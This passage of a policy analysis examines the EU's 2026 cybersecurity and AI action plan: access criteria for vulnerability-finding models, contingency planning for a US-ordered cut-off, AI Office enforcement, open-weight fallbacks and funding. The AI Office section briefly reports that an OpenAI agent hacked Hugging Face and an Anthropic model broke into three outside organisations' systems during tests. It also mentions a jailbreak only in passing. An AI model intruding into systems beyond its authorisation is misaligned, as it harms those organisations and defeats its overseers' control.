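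A careful official could also have foreseen the problem before June. The White House's objection in April had shown that it wanted a say in who received Mythos, and Washington had earlier planned limits on advanced chips that varied between European countries. These precedents would explain why the Commission planned for a third-country authority restricting access, but they explain less well why it also planned for one withdrawing access.

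Near the end of the plan, the Commission argues for European models, warning that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". This fits what happened on 12 June, when Anthropic shut down both models within hours of Lutnick's letter. But the passage supports a proposal for private and public investment that the Commission had already made on 3 June, and fear of an American "kill switch" was common in European arguments about technology long before the shutdown. The order did not produce the policy, but it probably affected the wording, or at least made an old argument more persuasive.

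### How Virkkunen presented the plan

*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, delivered on 7 July, opened with the threat of attacks. Brokers on the grey market sell flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and a serious one can cost more than €1 million. Virkkunen said AI can now produce a working exploit in minutes or hours and needs only computing power. Attackers could use such flaws against infrastructure and a society that depends on digital systems. Her "immediate priority" was to find and repair the most critical flaws faster.

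She said that Europeans "must have access" to models with strong hacking abilities, and that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. She did not mention the American blocks. Some listeners will have thought of them, but she had made a similar argument for European capabilities in May, before the blocks.

She did not mention contingency measures either. They are also missing from the European Commission's press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes the Blueprint only as helping European organisations gain access. dpa-AFX therefore built its headline on a measure that the Commission hardly advertised, though it may have been the most newsworthy item for German readers a week after the order ended.

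The Commission had a reason to be tactful, since it was still trying to get ENISA access to Mythos and Anthropic was consulting the US government before restoring access abroad. Tact is not a full explanation, because Virkkunen had openly criticised the export controls in June. But by 7 July the controls were gone, and complaining again could have made the negotiations harder for little benefit.

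Members of Parliament from across the political spectrum largely supported the plan in the debate that followed, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Aura Salla, the Finnish member who had thought Europe was better off without Anthropic's models, said the main dependence was on infrastructure, not the models. Groothuis warned companies that hackers using the latest AI would test their systems and try to put them out of business. The Commission and ENISA were due to present the plan to a working group of national officials on cybersecurity on 20 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026).

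Virkkunen was much more direct about the blocks in a Financial Times interview in late July, which RIA Novosti's *В ЕС заявили о риске отключения Европы от американского ИИ* (2026) summarises. She said that governments able to cut other countries off from AI models can use that power in their own interests, and that the restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown how access could become a geopolitical tool. She wanted Europe to develop its own models faster while the Commission negotiated with Washington to keep access to the strongest American ones. RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency with an interest in quarrels between Europe and the United States, so its choice of quotations calls for some caution. The remarks are consistent with what Virkkunen had said in June, but she made them two weeks after the plan came out, so they are only indirect evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

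dpa-AFX was right that the plan came after the blocks began, but the blocks did not cause it. The Commission would very probably have published an action plan in the summer of 2026 without them, including some form of the Blueprint, because Parliament and the member states had been asking for both a strategy and access since the spring. The provision for a model withdrawn by a foreign government is the one part that it probably owes to the order of 12 June. The limits on GPT-5.6 have left no trace in the text that the events of the spring or the order to Anthropic could not equally explain.

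## The planned European Blueprint for access, and its measures for a cut-off

Section 2.3 of the action plan describes the Blueprint, and most of it covers how European organisations would gain access to a vulnerability-finding model. The Record called the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure, but the Commission has so far published only an outline of what it should contain.

### Who would qualify

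The Commission complains that companies restricting their models do not make clear which criteria they use to choose organisations, or how an organisation gets access. It believes this delays public authorities and infrastructure operators that could use the models to strengthen their defences. The two complaints fairly describe Project Glasswing at its launch in April.

The Commission will write the Blueprint in coordination with ENISA, which itself waited a long time for access to Mythos 5 (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The guidance is meant to show AI companies how they can give European organisations access.

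The Blueprint should set criteria for different types of organisation. The European Commission gives EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers as examples. Separate criteria make sense because these groups would use a model differently. A grid operator would mostly scan software it runs itself. A security company would scan its clients' systems, which can look much like an attack to the model's provider.

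The Blueprint should also describe how to identify the right organisations. For infrastructure, the NIS2 Directive is an obvious starting point. It covers 11 sectors of high criticality (including energy, banking, health and drinking water) and seven other critical sectors. But these sectors contain far more organisations than any company has admitted to a restricted programme, so someone would have to rank them.

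The ranking could change who gets access. Portugal cannot function without the company that runs its grid, but that company could hardly match the figure of 100 million people at risk for most of Glasswing's June entrants. If the Blueprint ranked operators by what a country would lose without them, Anthropic would have a reason to consider some that a worldwide head count leaves out.

The Commission also wants security criteria so that access under the Blueprint does not create undue risk, but it has not said what they would be. They would probably have to cover who inside an organisation can use the model, how the organisation protects its accounts, and who owns the organisation. Ownership matters because of the American objections to SK Telecom. If the European checks would miss such a case, Anthropic and the US government would have little reason to rely on them.

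Section 2.3 does not mention what the provider can learn about its users, which was an open question in ENISA's talks with Anthropic. This would worry operators because an organisation that scans its own software with a hosted model produces a list of its weaknesses on another company's servers.

### How access would work

The Blueprint should include a "mechanism to streamline the provision of access to eligible entities". The Commission does not describe it further, so it could range from a common application form to an office that vets each organisation once for all providers. The office would save much more time, but only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted its decisions.

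The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a European process could also cause delays. If it differs too much from the American one, companies may have to put the same model through several inconsistent procedures before defenders can use it. The Commission will find this hard to avoid because the White House has not published its framework, so European officials can match the American criteria only if Washington shares them privately.

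The mechanism should also encourage companies to tell Europeans early about restricted programmes they are planning. With a few weeks' notice of Glasswing's launch, ENISA could have proposed European candidates. Early notice would have helped less in June, because OpenAI's staff learned of the limited release of GPT-5.6 only two days before it began. Whether a company could tell Brussels about a model during the US government's own early preview would depend on its agreement with Washington.

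Finally, European organisations with access to a model would share what they learn from it, as the ECB asked American banks to do in May. A hospital that has worked out how to sort hundreds of reported flaws could save another hospital weeks of work, even if that hospital only has a weaker model.

### Progress by December 2026

The Commission promised the Blueprint for the fourth quarter of 2026. In August its web page on the action plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026), still listed the Blueprint as future work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commission's AI Office updated the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers, on its work under the plan. By early December no finished Blueprint, draft or public consultation was publicly known, though the Commission still had until the end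 of the month.

Anthropic announced a verification programme in October without waiting for the Blueprint. The programme takes applications and addresses part of the complaint about how to get access, but not the complaint about how Anthropic chooses who gets it.

### Measures for a cut-off, and joint purchase

The contingency measures would set out actions to take "at EU level" if a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a relevant model. They are therefore mainly instructions for EU bodies, and individual companies would still need their own plans. The Commission has not said what these actions would be, who would decide that a cut-off had begun, or how fast anyone would have to respond.

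These measures have to cover cut-offs by a company and cut-offs by the US government. If Anthropic removes a European company from its programme, the Commission can ask why, point to the agreed criteria and help the company fix whatever was wrong. Anthropic is then free to reverse its decision. But if the US Commerce Department requires a licence, the agreed criteria cannot lift that restriction, and Anthropic may be unable to supply the model even if it accepts every European argument.

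OpenAI itself restricted the GPT-5.6 preview, but did so at the White House's request. The contingency measures will need to cover informal requests like this as well as formal orders.

The Commission will also explore with member states how to use existing funding, including joint procurement, when Europeans need a frontier model quickly "for general use". In joint procurement, several public buyers share one contract, so a small country's cybersecurity agency could get the same terms as Germany's, and the provider would negotiate only once.

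The Commission promises only to "explore" joint procurement. It names no budget, buyer or date, and joint procurement is not among the plan's nine key actions. Money would also not have given Europeans access to Mythos, because Anthropic promised free usage to its chosen partners and other organisations could not buy the model. A joint contract would be more useful for models that companies are willing to sell, such as GPT-5.6 after 9 July.

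### Illustration: a grid operator on the night of 12 June

The following case is invented. No European grid operator is publicly known to have had Mythos 5. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported four days after the order that no European bank had Mythos either. But the case is possible, because Anthropic had admitted organisations from the power industry at the start of June.

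Suppose the company running a mid-sized EU country's high-voltage grid has access to Mythos 5. On Friday evening, its security team starts scanning the software that opens and closes switches at substations, which should take all weekend. At 7 pm Brussels time, the US government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down. Lutnick's letter arrives at 11:21 pm, and the model stops responding at about 4 am. The team has reports of forty possible flaws, but the model has confirmed only six.

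Early notice would have helped a little. If Anthropic had warned its users when the letter came, the operator would have had more than four hours, and the team could have saved its reports and told the model to check the most worrying flaws first. Without that warning, the team has 34 unconfirmed reports that it must keep secret and check by other means. As the Commission describes it, notice covers programmes that are about to open, so the Blueprint would have to extend it to closures. Even then, Anthropic had no details to pass on at 7 pm and still hoped to change the officials' minds.

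A substitute model could have done much of the remaining work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available on Saturday morning, and OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European defenders. If the operator had already tested one of them on the same software and signed a contract, it could have resumed the scan that day. Otherwise, its lawyers and security staff would first have had to approve sending the grid's control software to another company, which could easily have taken weeks. The EU could shorten the delay by testing substitutes in advance and publishing which ones are good enough for each task.

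The weaker models would probably have missed some flaws that Mythos 5 could find. They also came from American companies, so the US government could have blocked them too. It could not have blocked an open-weight model running on the operator's own machines. Human testers could also have done part of the work. In the action plan, the Commission encourages governments to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private security firms, to scan for vulnerabilities and run test attacks. The operator could have asked for a team from the Reserve to examine the substation software.

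An EU-level contact would have been most useful after the first weekend. ENISA could have told the operator whether anyone else had already scanned the same software, and the Commission could have collected the names of all the European organisations that had lost access. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to American organisations on 26 June, the Commission could have asked him to add specific European ones that had already passed published security checks. The list could also have supported an application by Anthropic for a licence to supply foreign users, which the order allowed. But US officials could still have refused, and no application could have restored the model that night.

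If the operator and a dozen others had bought access together, their contract could have required Anthropic to keep the results available after a shutdown, switch them to an older model immediately, refund unused credit and restore their access as soon as the law allowed. It could not have required Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 running for them, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier from doing what the law forbids.

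Running the models in a European data centre would not have helped either, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Better checks on users' nationality would only have let Americans keep using the models.

While the licence requirement lasted, only the US government could let the operator use Mythos 5 again. After 30 June the decision was formally Anthropic's, though the company was still consulting the government about its foreign partners. Proof that the operator met agreed criteria could have helped at that stage, because Anthropic could have shown it to officials who were worried about who had the model.

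### Guidance or power

Critics told Bertuzzi that the plan showed the EU's habit of answering hard problems with paperwork. The main objection to the Blueprint is that companies can ignore it. The Commission states that the Blueprint will create no new obligations for providers, and does not say what would happen if one refused to use the criteria. The Record article adds that without strong AI companies of its own, the EU has to rely on regulation and the appeal of its market of about 450 million customers.

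The EU has some legal power over the companies, but that power is poorly suited to securing access. The Commission can now examine the most powerful models, have them withdrawn from the European market, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. None of these powers obliges a company to supply a grid operator. The Commission could threaten to ban a company's other models until it shared its best one, but carrying out the threat would deprive European customers of those models too.

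In its press release, the European Commission repeats Virkkunen's argument from May that existing law is sufficient. The argument is more convincing for patching and risk management, which NIS2 and other laws already cover, than for access to models, which they do not cover.

A better reason is safety. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, gives releasing a model in stages as an example of how to reduce risk. The Commission wants the Blueprint to add more safeguards of this kind. It would be awkward for the EU to penalise companies for restricting releases when its own guidance recommends it. A legal right to access could also give a dangerous model to an organisation that cannot protect it.

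There are also practical arguments for guidance, which the Commission did not make. Guidance can appear within months, while a new EU law usually takes years to negotiate and apply. Companies also seem more willing to cooperate with bodies that cannot punish them. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to let Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. The Commission cannot fully copy that advantage, because the office that would help write the guidance also enforces the AI Act.

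ENISA's experience is some evidence that persuasion can work, because no law entitled the agency to the models it obtained from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's enforcement powers began about five weeks before it confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, but nothing public shows whether those powers influenced Anthropic. The Commission also negotiated on ENISA's behalf for months. A regional water company has no such help, so it has much more to gain from a standard procedure.

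The critics are right that the plan gives the EU no new power, but how much that matters depends on who is blocking access. A binding duty might have helped in April and May, when Anthropic was choosing its partners and declining European requests. On 12 June, it would have left Anthropic with contradictory orders from Brussels and Washington, and the company would almost certainly have obeyed Washington because its headquarters, staff and servers are under American jurisdiction. The Commission could strengthen the voluntary plan by asking companies to endorse the Blueprint publicly, so that they would at least need to explain a later refusal.

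### Negotiating with Washington

European governments had a chance to raise the American ban in person at the G7 meeting in Evian, France, which began three days after the ban and ran from 15 to 17 June. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the EU also takes part. Its digital ministers had already made secure AI one of four priorities on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026). The ban made the subject more urgent. Andrea Renda, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset" about the difference in treatment.

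At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Rose and colleagues that the scheme would have exempted a limited number of countries or companies from the ban. Exempting a country might benefit every eligible organisation there, but Washington would have to trust that government's checks. Exempting individual companies would let Commerce vet each one, as it did for the American list on 26 June, but smaller European organisations would probably be the last to get access.

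President Emmanuel Macron argued that sharing was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports that he expected progress within weeks. At a lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen similarly said that both sides had an interest in Europeans being able to "safely use the best AI models" (The National, 2026), and pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected.

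Von der Leyen's argument is stronger than Macron's for vulnerability-finding models, since an attack on a European bank can spread to its American partners. Macron's argument depends on customers being able to switch to another supplier. They could do so for ordinary programming, but no European company sold a substitute for Mythos 5.

The summit produced no exemption. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. When the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote about the action plan in July, it knew of no concrete progress on trusted partners. Washington had withdrawn the order imposing the ban by then, which removed much of the pressure for a deal, although a deal would be most useful if reached before the next ban.

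The Commission does not mention the trusted partners scheme in the action plan. It says that like-minded countries should cooperate so that advanced models stay secure and "available for trusted uses", but most of its specific proposals are about other things. In the G7, it will promote a common understanding of the risks and cooperation on standards and model evaluation. It will work with individual countries through existing digital partnerships and cyber dialogues, giving priority to evaluation, critical infrastructure and fixing vulnerabilities. It also wants governments to hold regular talks with the leading AI companies and plans closer exchanges with NATO.

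Shared evaluations would help governments agree on how dangerous a model is. They could have shortened the dispute over the Amazon report, but they would not have resolved American worries about foreign users. Washington would also need confidence in the organisations receiving the model. The Blueprint could help build that confidence, because the Commission intends it as a basis for international cooperation. If American officials accepted its security criteria, Europeans who met them could become the trusted partners discussed at Evian.

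The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a permanent transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they disrupt access. The group would build on a promise in the EU-US trade framework to pursue an agreement on recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. Existing international export control groups are too slow, according to the paper, because they have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists.

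It also argues that the United States needs its allies, because Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain and no credible controls on frontier AI could work without them. The argument is good for keeping advanced chips from China but weaker for a hosted model, which Anthropic could switch off from California without allied help. Europe would have to link the two issues by offering cooperation on chip controls in return for advance warning and a quick licensing procedure for vetted organisations. The Commission has not publicly proposed such a bargain. Uuk reported that by late November officials in Brussels were looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

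## European testing, open models, computing power and investment

The Blueprint and the talks with Washington can help only if American companies and officials agree to share their models. The Commission intends most of its other measures to build up Europe's own resources, including test networks, evaluators, computers and eventually frontier models. Some of these would still be useful after another order like that of 12 June, while others would stop working because they depend on the blocked model.

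### The secure testing platform

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, are building a platform where organisations can test AI tools on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that staff can attack and repair without touching the real one. A hospital, for example, can't safely try a vulnerability-finding model on the network that runs its intensive care unit, because the model might crash a machine while confirming a flaw. The Commission wants the platform to serve finance, energy, health, transport and public administration.

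Under the action plan, participants would use their own access keys to connect to AI models from the platform, pay their own costs and choose their own tools. An access key is a secret string of characters that a company such as Anthropic gives each customer, whose software sends it with every request. ENISA would decide who can take part and would combine the results. The European Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can, and invites companies to lend theirs in return for a share of the combined findings.

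This keeps the platform cheap but does not protect users against a cut-off. If Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 again, every key for it would become useless and any test in progress would stop. The platform also doesn't help organisations that Anthropic has turned down, because they have no key to bring.

Operators could still use it to test substitutes before an emergency. A grid operator could run the same exercise with Mythos 5, a model on general sale and an open-weight model, and count the flaws each one missed. The Commission has asked ENISA for guidance on using available models securely, but not for a comparison of substitutes.

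ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform in October, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). There was no public sign in early October that it had opened. It is due by the end of December.

### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

Since 2 August the Commission has had the legal power to examine a model without being a customer. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes how the powers of the Commission's AI Office build on one another. The office can demand technical documents from the maker of any general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or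 withdraw the model from the European market.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask the company for the model's source code and weights, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company turn off its logs so that it can't watch what the evaluators do. The rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

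But the Commission can use this access only to evaluate the model. The law, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation either to check whether a company is complying with the Act or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. Each request must state its purpose and reasons.

If the Commission obtained a copy of the weights, it could in theory keep running the model after a cut-off. However, it can only demand access that suits the evaluation, which might mean only supervised use of the weights on the company's own machines. A US order like Lutnick's would also stop Anthropic from delivering the weights.

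The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence points to a breach of the Act. This power is narrower than the one Lutnick used, since it depends on a breach of published law and doesn't distinguish between users by nationality, but it would still leave Europeans without the model.

The Commission has the least leverage when a foreign government withdraws a model. In May, Sioli told the Parliament's committee that Anthropic would have to be subject to her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU, LaCasse reported. But the Commission would gain nothing by threatening to remove a model from the European market if the US government had already forbidden Anthropic to offer it there.

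As far as outsiders can tell, Regnier's warning that the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos from August has not been tested. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes ENISA's testing arrangement as voluntary, and the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. The article therefore goes too far in calling the tests one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

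### How the AI Office has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and says the office may use its formal powers where these discussions are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had received requests by 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

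OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). During tests over the summer, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under the Act.

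These cases also raise the question of when the Act starts to apply. Lawyers cited in Constantin's article argue that its exemption for research covers models still in testing, and Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission has to wait until a model reaches Europe, by which time the US government and selected American partners may have had it for weeks.

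The AI Office also has few people for the work. Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. Christoph cites the non-profit Pour Demain's recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models.

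### The EU evaluation capacity and its British rival

AISI appeals to OpenAI and Anthropic largely because it has no regulatory power. If AISI finds before a launch that a safeguard fails, the company can fix it and lose only some time, whereas the AI Office may use the same finding as evidence for a fine. AISI also has a head start, since it was already testing Mythos Preview in April, when the Commission had no access.

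The Commission notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and promises to fund an "EU evaluation capacity" through a dedicated call for proposals. The evaluators would measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They would have to cover cybersecurity and could cover other dangers, such as the misuse of biology. They would not certify models, and the AI Office would remain the regulator.

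Companies might be more willing to use evaluators that are separate from the regulator. But the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires companies to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations, so the regulator would still see a bad result. This requirement could also apply to reports by AISI in London, so a company might gain less than it seems by choosing AISI to test its models.

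European evaluators would lose access to a withdrawn model like everyone else. Under the June order, neither a Spanish evaluator nor a Spanish bank could have used Mythos 5. But the evaluators' knowledge of the model would still be useful. In June the Commission had no European assessment of whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious, so it could object to discrimination but not to the technical case for the order. Evaluators who had already tested Fable 5 could have advised it within days.

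The Commission plans to have this capacity in 2027, so it did not yet exist in December 2026. According to Uuk, Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations.

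### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is the most obvious protection against a cut-off, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy remotely. CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* says staff wrote parts of it with the help of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, running on CERT-EU's own systems. That copy would have kept working if the US government had restricted Llama in June, although helping to write a document is much easier than finding flaws in an operating system.

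The best open-weight models have become much better at hacking, and most come from China. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test where its predecessor had scored 33%, The Next Web reported. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An older Moonshot model had already found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the code that Amazon tested.

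That makes an open model a fallback for much routine scanning. The evidence doesn't show that an open model could replace Mythos 5 on a well-defended program such as Firefox, where the gap between a good model and the best one was very large in the spring. The strongest closed models have also improved since then, as AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed. A European defender who switched to an open model would still be behind an attacker with access to the best closed one.

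Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5% on the hacking test if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. This was a responsible decision, but it shows that Moonshot still has some control over Europe's fallback. Nobody can switch off the version Europeans already have, but Moonshot decides how good the next one will be at finding flaws and whether to publish its weights.

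In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. This is true of future versions of those models, but much less true of copies already on European machines. A bank that depends on Anthropic can lose its model overnight, while one that depends on Moonshot risks gradually falling behind.

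Europeans also may not be able to trust a Chinese model's answers. CEPA describes an Estonian report that found that DeepSeek, another Chinese model, added official Chinese positions to answers about the war in Ukraine without being asked. A separate audit found DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers on the war largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points, which testing only in English would have missed.

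Political bias hardly matters when a model is looking for a memory error. The danger for security teams is that a model may work well in most tests but overlook flaws in certain products. A team can confirm a reported flaw by running an exploit, but this doesn't reveal flaws the model misses. Scanning the same software with models from different makers would reduce this risk. Running the Chinese model on a machine cut off from the internet would prevent it from sending the results anywhere.

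ENISA and the JRC confirmed in October that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. ENISA was trying out a couple of them, Stanciuc reported, while the JRC was comparing Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. The JRC had not asked the Chinese developers for special access, and the Commission did not plan to use the models in its daily work. An official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, so a grid operator may not learn what it needs to know from them.

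The main European alternative is Mistral, which released Mistral Large 4 the same week and described it as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. Politico reported that week that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models, which suggests that some European customers care more about performance than where a model comes from.

### AI Factories and the infrastructure argument

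An open-weight model is only useful to an organisation that has a computer large enough to run it. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which has to be spread over the memory of several expensive AI chips. A large bank could buy that equipment, but a regional water company probably could not.

The Commission wants to open the AI Factories, publicly funded centres built around European supercomputers, to organisations that need to "test, train and deploy" advanced models for cybersecurity. The water company could then use an open model to scan its software on a European machine, and an American order to Anthropic or OpenAI would not stop it. Of all the measures in the plan, this combination of open models and European computing power would remain the most effective after a cut-off.

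It is also the only one of the nine key actions without a date. The Commission says it "will aim to make available" the computing capacity, but has not said how much or who would get priority in an emergency. After a cut-off, many organisations would probably want the same machines at once. They would also have to trust a shared centre with the software that controls their pumps or power lines. The Commission wants some centres to offer controlled and auditable environments, but operators would need to approve these before an emergency. By December, no capacity was publicly known to have been reserved for this purpose.

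Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, argued in the debate on the plan that Europe's dependency is "not primarily about AI models" but about "the infrastructure they rely on". She also said that Europe had strong AI research but too few companies at the frontier. Cloud market figures support her point about infrastructure. EU providers' share fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, while three non-EU companies now hold more than 70%, according to Commission figures cited by The Record. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Europe has 5–6% of the world's computing power for AI, compared with roughly 75% in the United States.

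In June, Europeans lacked a model of their own that could do the same work as the blocked American ones. American cloud services kept running, and European data centres would have made no difference, so her argument does not explain what happened.

Her argument is stronger on what Europe could do next time. A European company that runs Kimi on an American cloud doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it still relies on a company that must obey US government orders. Moving to a European cloud takes time, and European providers have such a small share of the market that they might not have enough suitable machines for everyone who wanted to move. Europe would also need far more computing power than it has now to train a frontier model.

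Even the AI Factories are only partly independent, because most of their AI chips come from American companies. Installed chips would keep working after a new export control, but the US government could limit future deliveries.

In June the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's data centres and reserve public computing power for frontier projects. The Parliament and national governments must approve it before it becomes law.

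### European frontier models

In the spring debate on Mythos, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei said Europe needed "equivalent firepower", Agence Europe reported. A European frontier model would provide that, and an American order could not directly withdraw such a model. But The Record notes that no frontier AI laboratory is headquartered in the EU, and the Centre for Future Generations does not count Mistral's models as frontier models.

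The most concrete public project is EUROPA, a consortium that won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The prize is time on the EU's supercomputers to develop an advanced open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. If the consortium publishes the weights as planned, any European organisation could keep a copy.

The EUROPA model is less certain to be good at finding vulnerabilities. Fluency in Maltese or Finnish is valuable to public administrations, but programmers everywhere use the same few programming languages. To match Mythos Preview at hacking, EUROPA would probably need to come close to it in general coding and reasoning, which depends more on computing power and skilled researchers than on the number of human languages it covers. No finished EUROPA model was publicly known by early December.

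The Commission is also working with France and Germany on a European Frontier AI Initiative to pursue ambitious research, attract talented people and help researchers start companies. In July the partners were still setting it up, and the Commission gave no launch date, budget or target for a model. A separate programme funds a network of research laboratories working on frontier AI. These projects may help Europe in several years, but none could have replaced Mythos 5 in 2026.

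The Commission also promised a smaller project that could be useful sooner. By the end of 2026, it will launch a competition for an AI system that helps security teams repair flaws. AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them, which favours attackers. A repair tool does not have to match the best model at hacking. However, the plan does not require entrants to use a European or open-weight model. If the winning tool were built on Claude, it would stop working if Claude became unavailable.

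### The money

One of the two specific sums mentioned in the plan is €200 million for research on AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI. The money comes from two existing EU programmes and covers the period to the end of the current EU budget in 2027. It includes three large projects, due to start at the end of 2026, on defences that can detect an attack and repair the system automatically. The Commission describes these as investments "already being made", so they are not a response to the June order.

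The other sum is €100 million that the European Innovation Council Fund, which buys stakes in young technology companies, was due to invest by the end of 2026. It is for start-ups and growing companies in strategic defence technology. AI and cybersecurity firms are to receive only part of it, and the Commission has not said how much. Some summaries wrongly present the full amount as money for AI and cybersecurity.

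By contrast, the Commission estimates that building frontier AI in Europe would take "hundreds of billions" of euros, and says that public money can cover only some of this. Even if that means only €200 billion, the two sums together come to 0.15% of it. The Record compares them with Meta's spending on investments such as data centres, which it expected to reach about $125 billion in 2026. At that rate, Meta spends the equivalent of both sums in about a day. Neither sum is meant to pay for a frontier model, so the comparison is of little use in judging whether the research is worthwhile, but it does show that the plan's own money is far less than a frontier model would cost.

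The Commission hopes to close the gap with a new European body that would buy stakes in large technology projects. Public money would go in first, to reassure private investors so that they put in much more. The body would also invest in clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence, so AI would get only a share. The Commission proposed it on 3 June and began consulting national governments and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender.

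Buying stakes suits frontier AI better than research grants do, because a laboratory needs very large sums for years before it earns much. But private investors would have to believe that a European laboratory could compete with American companies that already have the customers, the computers and the best models. European governments could help persuade them by promising to buy the laboratory's products, which would give it some income even while its models were weaker than the American ones.

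The Commission argues, without giving an estimate, that not building European frontier AI could cost even more than building it, and that this cost will grow as the gap widens. A few weeks without Fable 5 cost Europeans little, but a long cut-off from models that had become part of hospitals, banks and power grids could be extremely expensive. The investment body was still a proposal under consultation in July, and by early December there was no public sign that it had started to invest.
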